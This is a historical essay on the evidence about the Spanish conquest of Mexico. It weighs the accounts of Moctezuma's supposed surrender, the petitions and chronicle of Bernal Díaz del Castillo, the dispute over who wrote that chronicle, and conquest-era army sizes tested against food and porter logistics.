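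Cortés used the killing of some Spaniards near the coast as a pretext to insist that Moctezuma stay with him until he had cleared his name. He promised that Moctezuma would not be a prisoner and would remain "in the full possession of his liberty". Yet a few lines later he mentions the time when "Moctezuma was my prisoner". When Cortés had the lord responsible for the killings burned, along with fifteen others, he kept Moctezuma in irons for the day.

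Díaz del Castillo, in *Spaniards Put Moctezuma under House Arrest*, says he accompanied Cortés, five captains and the two interpreters after the Spaniards had spent the night praying. In his version, Malinche advises Moctezuma to go quietly because the Spaniards will honour him if he does and otherwise kill him.

### How the defence turned out

Cortés dealt with his next rival much as he had dealt with Velázquez. In December 1521 a royal official, Cristóbal de Tapia, arrived to take over the government. Cortés avoided meeting him and sent representatives of the new Spanish towns, one of them hastily founded for the purpose, to say that they respected Tapia's orders but would not carry them out. Tapia left, probably with a bribe. Cortés's third letter, of May 1522, describes the siege of Tenochtitlan and portrays officials like Tapia as putting their own interests before the emperor's.

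On 15 October 1522 Charles named Cortés governor of New Spain on the advice of a special tribunal. Velázquez could still sue him for debts, but could claim no credit for the conquest. Cortés's letters had helped his case, as had the fall of Tenochtitlan and the arrival of Mexican gold. In his fourth letter, of October 1524, Cortés attacked Fonseca by name and threatened to have Velázquez arrested in Cuba, which alarmed the Council of the Indies. A judge came in 1526 to begin his residencia. The fifth letter, written that year, is mostly about his disastrous march to Honduras. Elliott finds in it a humbler man who dwelt on God's power and his own weakness.

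Cortés's letters were legal documents as well as stories. Gómez-Aguado de Alba cites their editor, Ángel Delgado, who notes that they could serve as sworn statements and did so in the residencia. Cortés therefore took a risk if he wrote something that hundreds of witnesses could deny. But few of them could follow a conversation in Nahuatl, so few could dispute his account of what Moctezuma said.

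### The Bible and Castilian law

Moctezuma's speeches contain phrases that a Christian reader would have recognised. He thanks his gods that what his people had long expected has happened in their own time, and the Mexican archaeologist Eulalia Guzmán noticed that Simeon gives similar thanks in Luke's Gospel when he sees the infant Jesus. At the end of his speech of welcome, Moctezuma lifts his clothes to show that he is made of flesh and bones. Elliott compares this with the risen Jesus telling his disciples that a spirit has neither. The idea of a "natural lord" whose vassals owe him obedience comes from Castilian law.

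This shows who composed the Spanish text, but it doesn't prove that Moctezuma said nothing similar. His words reached Cortés through two interpreters, and Cortés wrote them down almost a year later. Any Spaniard recording the speech would have used phrases he already knew. The legal terms are more suspicious than the biblical ones, because Cortés's case depended on them.

The story of the returning lord may have had a local source. Díaz reports that two Tlaxcalan lords told Cortés of a prophecy that men would come from the east and rule the land. Elliott thinks Cortés could have heard something like this on the march and embellished it. Friars only later developed the story that Cortés was a returning god.

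### Evidence for a real submission

Prescott and many later historians believed Cortés. Others have accepted part of his account. The seventeenth-century historian Antonio de Solís thought Moctezuma swore loyalty without meaning it, so that the Spaniards would leave, and the Mexican historian Silvio Zavala stressed that the rulers who submitted were prisoners.

The chronicles add little, because Díaz follows Gómara here and Gómara follows Cortés. The sworn testimony is better evidence. Several soldiers reported some kind of vassalage, according to a New York Review of Books review of Restall's book that relies on research by the historian Hugh Thomas. Some of them were testifying against Cortés and had no wish to help him. But these opponents also held land and labour in a country whose conquest had to be lawful, so they had reason to keep the story of the surrender. They also testified years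 after the second letter was printed in 1522.

Moctezuma's family also said that he had submitted peacefully. Molina Villeta (2024), in *Rendición, convivencia y muerte en Tenochtitlán*, cites petitions that historians have seldom used. In 1547 Juan Cano, the husband of Moctezuma's daughter Isabel, declared that his father-in-law had offered Cortés the land and the city in peace and had died in the king's service. Three of Moctezuma's great-grandchildren said much the same in 1586. Molina Villeta asks why Isabel, who disliked Cortés, would support his version if it was false. She had an obvious reason, since her husband was asking the Crown to return her father's property, and the claim was stronger if Moctezuma had given his empire to the king than if he had lost it in a war.

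Some Spaniards doubted the surrender from early on. Las Casas asked why Moctezuma would hand his kingdoms to enemies who served a king he did not know. He also recalled that when he asked Cortés what right he had to seize Moctezuma, Cortés conceded the point and quoted the Gospel in Latin, saying that whoever does not enter by the door is a thief and a robber. Pastrana Flores mentions a pamphlet from late 1521 or early 1522 that includes no submission. In it, Moctezuma advises letting the Spaniards in, and his own people depose and execute him. The pamphlet is unreliable, but it shows that the surrender was not yet part of every account.

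### A courtesy or a transfer of power

The welcome speech in Book Twelve of the Florentine Codex shows how Cortés could have misunderstood or twisted a courtesy, as Restall and Townsend think he did. Moctezuma tells Cortés that he has reached his city and come to his own mat and seat, which Moctezuma has been keeping for him for a short while, and invites him to rest in his palace.

Molina Villeta reads this as an even clearer submission than the one in Cortés's letter. Pastrana Flores finds an explicit handover of power only in Durán's and Ixtlilxochitl's histories, among those of the indigenous tradition. He also concludes that Nahua ideas of sacred and political power made it impossible for a tlatoani to give up his office in this way. Molina Villeta objects that the Spaniards' arrival had created an exceptional situation.

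Reading the speech as courtesy fits better with what Moctezuma did next, since both sides agree that he went on governing. However, the speech comes from the opening part of Book Twelve, which Lockhart distrusted, so it shows how Nahuas of the 1550s imagined the welcome. Pastrana Flores's argument also leaves room for something less than abdication. Moctezuma had already offered yearly tribute if the Spaniards would turn back, and he may have made a similar promise in Tenochtitlan, which Cortés could then have described as vassalage.

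### Brooks and Restall

The Australian historian Francis Brooks focused on Moctezuma's arrest. In a 1995 article, which Molina Villeta summarises, Brooks called Cortés's account a drama in three acts. He argued that if Cortés had captured an emperor in November 1519, it was "beyond belief" that he would not have written to the king at once. Brooks accepted that Moctezuma might have lost his freedom, but only when Narváez landed in April 1520. Cortés would then have moved the event back five months to make it look as if he had controlled the city all winter.

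Cortés had beached his ships, so he could not easily have sent a letter that winter. But he could have written one and kept it until he had a ship, and he never claimed to have done so.

Restall took the argument further in *When Montezuma Met Cortés* (2018). According to the summary in Letras Libres (2019), Cortés centred his version on the meeting, and that version became the core of the traditional story. Restall thinks Cortés invented the surrender. He stresses that nothing the captains wrote during their 235 days in the city survives, although they were rebels who needed a paper trail and their leader was a trained notary. The Spaniards had escorts whenever they moved about during those months, and some of Moctezuma's men went with Cortés when he left to fight Narváez. Restall thinks these men were guarding Cortés, and even suggests that Moctezuma was the one who accepted a surrender.

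Moctezuma was quite plausibly in charge for most of the winter. The silence is weaker evidence that the surrender was pure invention, because Cortés said he had lost his papers, and we cannot know what they would have contained.

### An agreed pact

Molina Villeta thinks Cortés and Moctezuma made an alliance, which the Spaniards presented as a surrender and Moctezuma regarded as necessary. On this view, Moctezuma could have killed the Spaniards but knew that more would come. The main evidence is a contradiction in Cortés's own letter, which describes Moctezuma as a prisoner but also says he governed, went on excursions and declined an offer to go home. Díaz adds that Moctezuma and Cortés gambled together and laughed at each other's cheating. In 1526, when Cortés granted land to Moctezuma's daughter, he declared that her father had taken no part in the uprising.

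Cortés testified for his residencia in 1534 that Moctezuma had moved in with him willingly, but added that there had been a disguised guard. Together with Malinche's warning in Díaz, this makes the pact look much like a kidnapping. Molina Villeta also says that the friendship Díaz describes would have been impossible with a formal prisoner. Yet captors often treat a valuable hostage well, and Cortés needed Moctezuma's orders to keep the city quiet and supply his men with food.

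### Grunberg's objections to Restall

The harshest reply to Restall's book came from Grunberg (2022), a French historian of the conquistadors, in the journal *Estudios de Cultura Náhuatl*. He first complains that the book uses poems, an opera, engravings and films alongside the chronicles, and that it does not distinguish eyewitnesses from people who repeated hearsay, or early sources from late ones. He also warns against relying on sixteenth-century translations, because the translators shortened or embellished the originals.

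Grunberg says Restall neglects Spain itself, including its institutions and its long wars against the Muslims, and leaves out much of the Spanish scholarship. Restall replaces the word "conquest" with "invasion", but Grunberg defends it because for about half a century it officially meant taking possession of land and subjecting its people to the Crown. He also rejects the label "genocidal war" and a comparison between Cholula and the My Lai massacre in Vietnam.

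Grunberg lists factual mistakes too. Restall confuses several conquistadors, gets the size of the expedition wrong, and says the Spaniards built 44 brigantines for Moctezuma when there were at most four. Restall gives no source for the thousand Taíno slaves he mentions, and Grunberg finds no source for the Tlaxcalan "Triple Alliance" that Restall sets against the Aztec one. Grunberg also does not accept that Cortés was mediocre. Cortés consulted his captains but made the final decisions, and he quickly saw how to use the resentment of Moctezuma's subjects.

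Grunberg says Restall admits finding no sign in the archives that Moctezuma's surrender was an invention. He accuses Restall of denying the imprisonment without citing sources, although many witnesses described it. He also rejects Restall's view that the Spaniards murdered Moctezuma, arguing that only Moctezuma could have got them out of the city safely. Cano, although an enemy of Cortés, supported Grunberg's position when he told the chronicler Oviedo in 1544 that a stone thrown from outside had killed Moctezuma, his father-in-law. According to Durán's sources, however, the Mexica found Moctezuma stabbed, with the wound from the stone already healed.

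Finally, Grunberg quotes Restall as saying that we must fill the gaps in the documents with our imagination, and concludes that Restall's work is only an interesting study of how people have seen the conquest, not a history of it.

The objection about the imprisonment is the most serious, because some of the witnesses who described it wanted to damage Cortés. The mistakes about names and boats hardly affect Restall's main argument. Grunberg also relies on the supposed belief in Quetzalcoatl's return, for which the evidence is late. He largely agrees with Restall on the central question. Pastrana Flores lists Grunberg's 1995 history among the works that accept the surrender as fact, but in the review Grunberg writes that Moctezuma's submission to Charles V is very probably false.

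### What would settle it

A letter written in Tenochtitlan between November 1519 and April 1520 would do most to settle the dispute. If it mentioned a submission, Cortés could not have made the story up after losing the city, and if it described Moctezuma as a free host, Brooks would be right about the arrest. Early statements by Narváez's men would also help if they recorded what Cortés's soldiers were saying in May 1520, before he wrote his second letter. Molina Villeta thinks conclusive new evidence is very unlikely to appear.

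A copy of the notary's lost record would prove that a ceremony took place, but not what Moctezuma thought he was agreeing to, because the notary could write down only what the interpreters told him in Spanish. To learn what Moctezuma thought, historians would need an account in Nahuatl from someone who had heard him speak.

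## Soldiers' petitions for reward and the reliability of Bernal Díaz

Cortés could plead his case to the emperor in long letters, but most of his men had to rely on a probanza de méritos, a file of sworn testimony about their services. Bernal Díaz del Castillo had two such files made in 1539, decades before he finished the longest eyewitness account of the war in Mexico. Historians can therefore compare what he wrote as an old man with what he had asked witnesses to confirm when he was in his forties.

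### How a man proved his services

The petitioner wrote a list of questions, each of which was really a statement about himself, and took it to a magistrate along with the witnesses he had chosen. The witnesses swore an oath and, for each question, told a notary whether they had seen the thing themselves, had heard about it or only believed it. The notary wrote down the answers and gave the petitioner a certified copy, which he could send to the Crown or carry to Spain.

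Conquistadors had good reason to have witnesses' testimony recorded early. As Martínez Martínez (2018) explains in *Bernal Díaz del Castillo*, once the people who had seen a man's deeds were dead, he had no other way to prove them. The notary's certificate made the testimony valid in any court at any later date.

A man's enemies also gave evidence in a residencia, but nobody spoke for the other side when Díaz's witnesses testified. The Crown's attorney could still challenge the result later. Notaries charged by the witness and the page, so a poor man also had reason to keep his file short.

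### The file of March 1539

Díaz wanted compensation for towns he had held in encomienda and lost when Spaniards founded new settlements in Chiapas and Tabasco. In February 1539 he presented five witnesses in Mexico City, but the viceroy told him to apply to the emperor. He went home to Espíritu Santo, a shrinking Spanish town near the Gulf coast, and on 29 March he gave a magistrate there a list of fourteen questions. No editor or biographer had mentioned this second file until Martínez Martínez described it.

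The questions covered Díaz's career in order. According to them, he had sailed to Yucatán with Francisco Hernández de Córdoba at his own expense and had received two dangerous wounds at Champotón. He had come back with Cortés, fought in Pedro de Alvarado's company at the siege of Tenochtitlan, and served under other captains from Coatzacoalcos to Chiapas. He had followed Cortés to Honduras and returned two years later naked and in debt, having gained nothing. He had never drawn a wage, he had lost his towns by force and without a hearing, and he could not support his two daughters. The last question was whether all this was common knowledge.

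The three witnesses sat on the town council with Díaz. In his questions, Díaz repeatedly stated that he had served "very well", and in one he added that he had done all he could. Pedro Tostado answered that Díaz had done "what he could, like the others", and had served very well because everyone there had. Julián Pardo believed Díaz would have served like a good man, as others did. The answers match because the witnesses all responded to the same phrases. None of them described any specific thing Díaz had done in battle.

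Another question concerned gold jewellery that Díaz had found at Chiapa, on which the king had received his fifth. The councillor Gonzalo Hernández confirmed this because he had heard it from Tostado, Pardo and their captain, Luis Marín. Tostado and Pardo were the other two witnesses, so Hernández added nothing they couldn't tell the notary themselves. All three knew of Díaz's voyages with Hernández de Córdoba and Cortés only by hearsay.

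Díaz took his papers to Madrid, where the Crown's attorney, Juan de Villalobos, replied in April 1540 that Díaz was not the conquistador he claimed to be and had not proved his case. On the same day, the Council of the Indies ordered the viceroy to find Díaz towns as good as the ones he had lost. Díaz won his grant despite lukewarm testimony and the attorney's objection, so a royal grant is not reliable confirmation of the services behind it, though historians sometimes treat it as such.

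### What such files distort and what they prove

A petitioner who writes the questions and picks the witnesses can easily exaggerate his own part and leave out his rivals and allies. He also dwells on hunger, wounds, debts and unmarried daughters, because he is asking for relief as well as a reward. In Martínez Martínez's summary, Díaz's fourteen questions mention no indigenous allies.

Díaz knew what the allies had done. In December 1569 he testified in a file for Leonor de Alvarado, the daughter of Pedro de Alvarado and granddaughter of the Tlaxcalan lord Xicotencatl the Elder. Jiménez (2018) prints his answers in *Bernal Díaz. Regreso a la silla del autor*. He swore that, after the will of God, the Spaniards had conquered New Spain through the help of Xicotencatl and the other lords, who had given them men, food and supplies. He had left this out of his own petition in 1539, but Leonor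 needed somebody to state it.

The files are much better evidence of where a man was, because it would have been hard to invent a whole career in front of people who had been there. Juan Jaramillo, the magistrate for Díaz's Mexico City file, was himself a veteran of the conquest, and the notary's father had fought at Tenochtitlan. Names, offices and the order of campaigns are also fairly reliable, especially when a witness swore that he had seen something rather than heard it from others.

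Some of the most believable details in the petitions are ones the petitioner did not need for his case. Díaz asked his witnesses about a warhorse that died on the Honduras expedition, to show what he had lost in the king's service. One witness in Mexico City remembered the day fondly because the hungry men had eaten well on the horse's meat.

### A councillor with a grievance

Díaz came from Medina del Campo, a Castilian town famous for its trade fairs, where his father was a councillor. The ages he gave in later documents suggest that he was born in about 1495. In the first chapter of his book (titled *Conquista de la Nueva España* in one edition), he says that he left Castile in 1514 with the governor Pedrarias Dávila. The British historian Hugh Thomas cites an entry in the Seville archives that supports this.

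After the siege of Tenochtitlan, Díaz helped found Espíritu Santo. Cortés granted him two towns in 1522, and later governors added others in 1527 and 1528. He lost the best of these towns, which led him to petition for the rest of his life. He moved to Guatemala in the early 1540s, complained that the towns he received there brought in little, and sat on the city council of Santiago for almost thirty years. He died in February 1584.

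In *Documentos inéditos acerca de Bernal Díaz del Castillo*, Núñez y Domínguez transcribes royal decrees of 1551 that give an idea of what Díaz asked for on a second visit to Spain. The Crown let him take 500 pesos' worth of goods to Guatemala duty-free. It also let him take three breeding donkeys, and three more a few months later. It recommended whoever married his daughter for a suitable office, and allowed him to go about with two armed servants because he had enemies. In 1567 Díaz wrote to Philip II in support of a judge he admired, inviting the king to cut off his head if any of it proved untrue. An official noted on the letter that there was nothing to answer.

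Díaz also pleaded poverty in his book, saying he had no wealth to leave his children except this "true and notable" account. But people who knew him described a respected man, and his eldest son inherited an encomienda that gave him a comfortable living. Although Díaz had certainly lost valuable towns, he had been one of the leading men of Santiago for many years when he wrote that sentence.

### The quarrel with Gómara

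Díaz says he was already writing when he came across Gómara's history, and stopped because his own words seemed so coarse beside it. Then he read it again, decided that Gómara was wrong from beginning to end, and resumed writing. He accused Gómara of inflating the size of the cities and the massacres, and of praising some captains at the expense of others. He was also sure that someone had "greased his palms", since Gómara had dedicated the book to Cortés's son Martín. Gómara's will shows that if Martín did promise money, he was slow to pay it.

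Díaz nevertheless depended on the book he attacked. Jiménez compared the two histories paragraph by paragraph and found that Díaz took his basic events and his sequence of places and dates from Gómara. The German scholar Eberhard Straub went further and called it plagiarism. Where the two agree, Díaz may therefore only be repeating Gómara. He is most useful where he contradicts Gómara or adds something, though he also had a grudge to satisfy.

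Much of what Díaz added came from his later life. In the 1540s Las Casas and other Dominicans were attacking the encomienda, and the council of Santiago was defending it. Díaz represented the council as its agent in 1546, and Jiménez finds its arguments about just war throughout his history. She thinks if he had written it the day after Tenochtitlan fell, it would have been much shorter and simpler.

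Pérez Martínez (2002) argues that Díaz began the book as a probanza, out of an economic grievance against Cortés, and reshaped it as circumstances changed. This fits well with a story Díaz tells, in which an educated reader of the manuscript told him that he needed witnesses and could not simply write "I did this". Díaz answered by citing letters of recommendation from Cortés and the viceroy, and the files he had shown the Council in 1540. By 1569, when he testified for Leonor de Alvarado, he was referring the court to his chronicle for further details, so his sworn evidence relied on a book that itself relied on his petitions.

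### Three versions of the book

Scholars usually suppose that Díaz began writing around 1551. He mentioned a written account of the wars when he testified in 1563, and in 1575 the president of the high court in Guatemala, Pedro de Villalobos, sent a manuscript to Spain. Díaz continued to work on the copy he kept. In its preamble he gives his age as over eighty-four, and judging by his earlier statements, he could not have been that old before about 1579.

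That copy is the Guatemala manuscript, which modern editors generally follow. Several people wrote it out. An earlier scholar found that the handwriting on some of its pages matches that of letters Díaz wrote in the 1550s. Guillermo Serés confirmed this finding in his 2011 edition, and Blasco (2019) accepts it in *La graciosa y gratuita disputa sobre la autoría de la Historia verdadera*.

The version sent to Spain was not printed until 1632, in an edition by the Mercedarian friar Alonso Remón. According to Thomas, Remón took care to give more importance to Bartolomé de Olmedo, a Mercedarian who had accompanied Cortés. The third version, the Alegría manuscript, is a copy that Díaz's son Francisco made after his father's death. It turned up in Murcia in 1930. Readers should therefore check which text a striking line in "Bernal Díaz" comes from, especially if it concerns Olmedo.

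### Did Cortés write it?

In 2012 the French scholar Christian Duverger argued in *Crónica de la eternidad* that Cortés wrote the history attributed to Díaz. In Duverger's account, Cortés dictated his story to Gómara in Valladolid in the 1540s while secretly composing a livelier version in the voice of a common soldier. Cortés hid his name, he says, because the Crown had banned his writings. Duverger holds that Cortés's son Martín took the manuscript to Mexico, that it somehow reached Guatemala, and that Díaz and Francisco altered it and claimed it as their own.

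Duverger thought that Díaz could barely write, since his surviving signatures differ. He doubted that a poor soldier could have known the ancient histories and romances that the author mentions. He also found it suspicious that no document from the conquest names Díaz, though he had supposedly been at Cortés's side throughout. He suggested that Díaz's family might have forged the file of February 1539, which survives only in copies.

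Martínez Baracs (2013), in *La hipótesis de Duverger*, found many errors in Duverger's book but thought historians could no longer avoid the question it raised. He also supplied a document Duverger had missed, the petition Cortés's men signed at Veracruz in June 1519, which has Díaz's name on it.

Thomas published a reply in the same issue. He had examined the service records of several hundred conquistadors and found that most of them could read and write. Díaz, a councillor's son from Medina del Campo, would have had plenty of chances to read, since the town sold books to all Spain and was the home of Garci Rodríguez de Montalvo, who wrote the best-known version of the romance *Amadís de Gaula*. Nearly all the chapter titles in both *Amadís* and Díaz's history begin with the word "How". Thomas also doubted that Cortés would have cared about the short biographies of ordinary soldiers near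 the end of the book, or that his talkative sons could have kept his authorship secret.

Jiménez disputed the motive that Duverger proposed. The ban Duverger had in mind was a 1527 order, obtained by Cortés's old enemy Narváez, to burn the printed copies of Cortés's letters. Cortés's agent at court, Francisco Núñez, later said he had got it revoked. He made this claim in a list of his own services during a lawsuit against Cortés, so it has some of the weaknesses of a probanza, but he referred to papers that the court could check. Cortés certainly went on writing to the emperor into the 1540s. Jiménez also pointed out how much of the book concerns the land that Espíritu Santo lost to newer towns. That loss had deprived Díaz of his living, but it would be a strange subject for Cortés to dwell on in secret.

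Martínez Martínez's discoveries make forgery even harder to believe. The March 1539 file survives among the papers of the 1540 case, along with three petitions by Díaz, one apparently in his own hand. In 1532 Díaz told the court in Mexico City that he had served as clerk on an official inspection of the Coatzacoalcos region. Several people also knew him as an author. Cristóbal Pérez, a legal agent, swore in 1593 that he had watched Díaz work on the chronicle in Guatemala, correcting what others had written. Pérez was testifying for one of Díaz's sons, but Alonso de Zorita, a former judge in Guatemala who had no such reason to favour the family, also named Díaz among the historians of the Indies.

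Serés, too, rejected Duverger's theory. The handwriting he accepts as Díaz's shows that Díaz could write, but it does not by itself prove that Díaz composed what he wrote down.

### Blasco's test

Blasco approached the question through stylometry, the measurement of writing style, using a program called stylo. It counts the most common words in each text and calculates how much their frequencies differ between any two texts. Most are small words such as "and" or "that", which writers use without thinking and would find very hard to disguise over hundreds of pages. The program then draws a tree in which the most similar texts share a branch.

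Blasco divided Díaz's history into 21 samples and Cortés's long letters to the emperor into nine, each of about 20,000 words, and compared their use of the 1,000 most common words. All 21 samples from Díaz fell on one branch and all nine from Cortés on another. The texts by Gómara, Las Casas and the other chroniclers he included were also separate from Díaz's. When he added Díaz's testimony for Leonor de Alvarado, it fell on the same branch as his history.

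He also counted phrases. "En aquella sazón" ("at that time") occurs 246 times in Díaz's history and never in Cortés's letters, while "que en ninguna manera" ("that in no way") occurs 24 times in Cortés and never in Díaz. Blasco warns that other writers of the period used many of these expressions, so no single one identifies an author. But when he searched the Spanish Academy's historical database for works from 1520 to 1568 that contain all of five expressions Díaz favoured, he found only Díaz's history and the chronicle of Cervantes de Salazar.

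Blasco's own results show a weakness in the method. Six shorter letters by Cortés formed a separate branch from his long ones. Blasco wondered whether somebody else had drafted them, but short business letters may simply differ from long narratives. If so, separate branches do not always mean separate authors, and a chronicle might differ from letters to an emperor for the same reason. The testimony of 1569 supports Díaz's authorship because it grouped with the chronicle despite being a legal document, although a notary wrote it down and much of it concerns the same war. Together with the handwriting, the petitions and the people who knew the author, the test leaves little reason to doubt that Díaz wrote the book.

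### Checking what he wrote

Díaz's most doubtful claim is that he took part in three expeditions to Mexico, with Hernández de Córdoba in 1517, Juan de Grijalva in 1518 and Cortés in 1519. In both files of 1539 he claimed only the voyages of 1517 and 1519. The letter of recommendation that Cortés wrote for him that February also leaves out Grijalva's. By 1557 Díaz was including Grijalva's voyage in sworn testimony, and he later gave it several chapters of his book. His descendants noticed the problem, and some followed the book while others followed the files. Two of his grandsons' service records merge the captains into one man, "Francisco Hernández Grijalva" or "Francisco Hernández de Grijalva".

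Jiménez defends him, suggesting that in 1539 it may have been unwise to boast of a voyage that Velázquez had paid for. She also finds the chapters too vivid to be invented. In one of them, locusts fly into the soldiers' faces during a fight at Champotón, and the men cannot tell them from arrows. But Díaz had fought and nearly died at Champotón the year before, so he could have moved a real memory from one battle to the other. Martínez Martínez argues more convincingly that Díaz was trying to persuade the Council that he was one of the first discoverers, and another early voyage would have helped his claim. He probably did not go, although he himself had complained that historians put men on conquests they had missed.

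Díaz's account of his encomiendas is also unreliable. In the book he says that Cortés sent him the grant for Chamula and that he still has it. The surviving grant is from Marcos de Aguilar, who governed briefly in 1527, and Díaz himself had named Aguilar as the grantor in 1539. He misremembered the year and recipient of Cortés's letter of recommendation. His warhorse did die on the Honduras expedition, but the book triples its value. The book also omits the gold jewellery from Chiapa, which he had listed among his services in both files. Martínez Martínez suspects that he left it out to make his poverty more convincing.

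These mistakes mostly concern rewards and reputation, where Díaz had something to gain, and they do not show that he was equally careless in describing a street fight or a march. There are fewer independent checks on his accounts of those events. The excavation at Ixtacamaxtitlan contradicted his description of the site, but a witness who had served with him in Alvarado's company described the hardships of the siege, and nobody has found a good reason to doubt that Díaz was there.

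Díaz could be careful under oath. When Leonor de Alvarado's lawyer asked about her father Pedro's famous leap over a gap in the causeway during the retreat from Tenochtitlan, Díaz said that he had not seen it and knew only what everyone said about it. He also declined to confirm that one of Pedro's sons was Xicotencatl's grandson. Yet he was less careful about his own record, swearing in the same testimony that he had been to New Spain twice before Cortés.

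## How large the armies and the death tolls were

Most witnesses said how many men had attacked them, although none could have known the number when the attackers were coming across a field of maize. Díaz could more reliably tell a court whether he had seen Alvarado leap a gap in the causeway. The account of a few Spaniards defeating many depends on these numbers, because it describes a Spanish force fighting a huge enemy almost alone.

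The *Second Letter of Hernando Cortés to Charles V* reports that more than 100,000 Tlaxcalans surrounded the Spaniards on one day in September 1519, and that more than 149,000 attacked their camp the next morning. Díaz, who fought in both battles, remembered 40,000 and 50,000. Accounts differ even more on the size of the Mexica army that caught the Spaniards at Otumba on 7 July 1520, during their retreat from Tenochtitlan. Cortés gave no figure, but Gómara gave 200,000. A modern military history, Fundación Yuste's *La conquista del Imperio mexica*, estimates about 40,000.

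| | Cortés | Gómara | Díaz | Others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tlaxcalans, first large battle | Over 100,000 | 80,000 | Over 40,000 | – |
| Tlaxcalans, attack on the camp | Over 149,000 | 150,000 | 50,000 | – |
| Spaniards killed in the flight from Tenochtitlan | 150 | 450 | Over 860, including the next few days | Townsend: 400–600 |
| Mexica army at Otumba | "Multitude" | 200,000 | No figure | Fundación Yuste: about 40,000 |
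| Allies at the siege | Over 75,000 at the start | 200,000 | About 24,000 at the start | Ixtlilxochitl: over 200,000 |
| Mexica dead in the siege | 67,000 killed or captured in three assaults; over 50,000 dead of hunger, bad water and stench | 100,000, besides hunger and disease | No figure | Ixtlilxochitl: 240,000 |

Cortés reported far fewer Spanish deaths than anyone else, in a letter to an emperor who had not yet decided whether to back him. Díaz's numbers for the attack on the camp and for the allies at the siege are about a third of Cortés's, but Díaz had not counted the men either. He reached 50,000 attackers by giving five Tlaxcalan captains 10,000 men each, and his 24,000 allies are three divisions of 8,000, a standard unit in the Nahua system of counting by twenties. He may have been listing units without knowing how full they were. He also enjoyed correcting Gómara's exaggerations,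 which gave him a reason to keep his own figures low.

The 149,000 is very hard to believe given Cortés's own figure for Tlaxcala's population, which is 500,000 in the 1843 English translation of his letter. Rojas (1986), in *Cuantificaciones referentes a la ciudad de Tenochtitlan en 1519*, estimates that men aged 15 to 52 made up about 30 per cent of the Mexica capital's population. At that rate, Tlaxcala would have had 150,000 such men, and practically all of them would have had to attack the camp on the same morning, the day after a battle.

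### Why the figures grew

Jiménez Martínez notes in *En torno a la población de México-Tenochtitlan en 1519* (2022) that the hope of reward also gave conquistadors a reason to inflate numbers. A victory over 150,000 men deserved a larger reward than one over 15,000, and nobody at court could check the figure. Jiménez Martínez also quotes the Scottish historian William Robertson, who observed in 1777 that guesses at a city's population are usually much too high, even when the observer has time to look and no reason to deceive.

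Spanish readers already knew stories of small Christian armies destroying huge ones. After the battle of Las Navas de Tolosa in 1212, Alfonso VIII of Castile told the pope that his side had killed 100,000 Muslims and lost about 25 or 30 men. Cortés gives a similar account of Tlaxcala, saying that his men carried the banner of the cross and suffered only fatigue and hunger in a day's fighting against 100,000 warriors.

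Writers also modeled their accounts on ancient history. The humanist Hernán Pérez de Oliva, who died in 1531 and never saw Mexico, retold these battles in polished prose. In his *Historia de la conquista de la Nueva España* (2018 edition), Spaniards surrounded by 100,000 men prove that courage is worth more than numbers. Díaz, describing the dead in Tenochtitlan, said he had read about the destruction of Jerusalem and did not know whether more people had died there. Fundación Yuste still compares Cortés's charge at Otumba with Alexander's at Gaugamela and with the battle of Las Navas.

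Even an honest soldier could hardly have counted the enemy, because from the ground he saw only the front ranks and the dust or maize behind them. Cortés writes that the attackers "covered the land", which is probably what he saw, and his figure of "more than 149,000" looks like an attempt to turn that impression into a number. His figures for smaller fights are more believable. In the first skirmish with the Tlaxcalans, he reports fifteen warriors, then four or five thousand reinforcements, and fifty or sixty enemy dead.

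Some numbers in Cortés's letters are plainly rhetorical. During the fighting of June 1520, Mexica leaders tell him they could lose 25,000 men for every Spaniard and still outlast them. With a thousand Spaniards in the city, that would mean 25 million deaths, as many as the highest modern estimate of central Mexico's entire population.

### Could anyone have fed 200,000 besiegers?

Food offers a way to test these figures without relying on the chroniclers. The anthropologist Ross Hassig worked out how much Aztec armies ate and carried in *Aztec Warfare* (1988), from which Scriptural Mormonism's *Ross Hassig on Aztec Army Trekking 1900* (2023) reprints extracts. A man ate about 0.95 kilograms of maize a day, a porter carried about 23 kilograms, and armies brought roughly one porter for every two warriors. Each porter's load therefore had to feed three men, who ate 2.85 kilograms a day, so it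 ran out after eight days even if it was all maize.

Gómara writes that Cortés had 200,000 men for a siege of about 75 days. At Hassig's ration, they would have needed 190,000 kilograms of maize a day, or about 8,260 porters' loads, and more than 14,000 tonnes over the whole siege.

The porters had to eat too. Hassig estimates that one Aztec army marched 1,900 kilometres in 59 to 99 days, or 19 to 32 kilometres a day. At that pace, a porter would have needed about four days each way to cover the roughly 100 kilometres between Tlaxcala and the lake. He would have eaten 7.6 kilograms of food on the round trip and delivered only 15.4. Supplying the whole army from Tlaxcala would have required about 12,300 porters to arrive each day and nearly 100,000 to be on the road at any time. In single file, two metres apart, each day's arrivals would have stretched for 25 kilometres, about a full day's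 march.

Hassig's ration of 0.95 kilograms may be too generous. It supplies 3,800 calories a day, while ACOUP's *Collections* (2022), an essay on the logistics of pre-industrial armies, says adult men need between 2,000 and 3,200. Even at 2,000 calories, the army would have needed more than 40,000 porters.

Tlaxcala cannot have fed such an army by itself, but the towns around the lake could have supplied much of the food, and canoes could have carried it. Rojas collects estimates that the chinampas, raised gardens in the lake, could feed between 100,000 and 171,000 people. He also cites a calculation that a city of 200,000 needed 40 million kilograms of food a year, or about 110 tonnes a day. Some of the food that normally went to Tenochtitlan could have gone to the besiegers once they had cut the city off.

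An army of 200,000 would still have needed 190 tonnes of food a day. It would have had to find this in the months before the autumn maize harvest, in country where armies had been fighting since the winter. The previous harvest had come in during the smallpox epidemic. So it is very unlikely that 200,000 men were in camp for the whole siege, though that many could have been there for a few days. In his letters (*Cinco Relaciones*, 2017 edition), Cortés writes that people came to help "every day", in numbers beyond counting. If men came for a few days and then went home, the largest totals may include many who were never there at the same time.

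Hassig considers very large armies possible, and accepts 200,000 warriors and 100,000 porters for an earlier Aztec war against Coixtlahuaca. By his figures, such a force would have had to get food from towns along its route within about eight days.

### How many people were in the city

Estimates of Tenochtitlan's population in 1519, including Tlatelolco, range from 30,000 to more than a million. No census from before the conquest survives, so historians have to estimate it indirectly.

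Many estimates of Tenochtitlan's population start with the 60,000 houses that chroniclers reported, often copying one another. Borah and Cook assumed six people to a house and arrived at 360,000. Edward Calnek, who studied colonial records of the city's house plots, thought the chroniclers had counted small families of about three, which gives 150,000 to 180,000. An early text by an author known as the Anonymous Conqueror gives the city only 60,000 inhabitants, but it survives in an Italian version whose translator may have misread the Spanish word for householders, and the author may never have been to the city.

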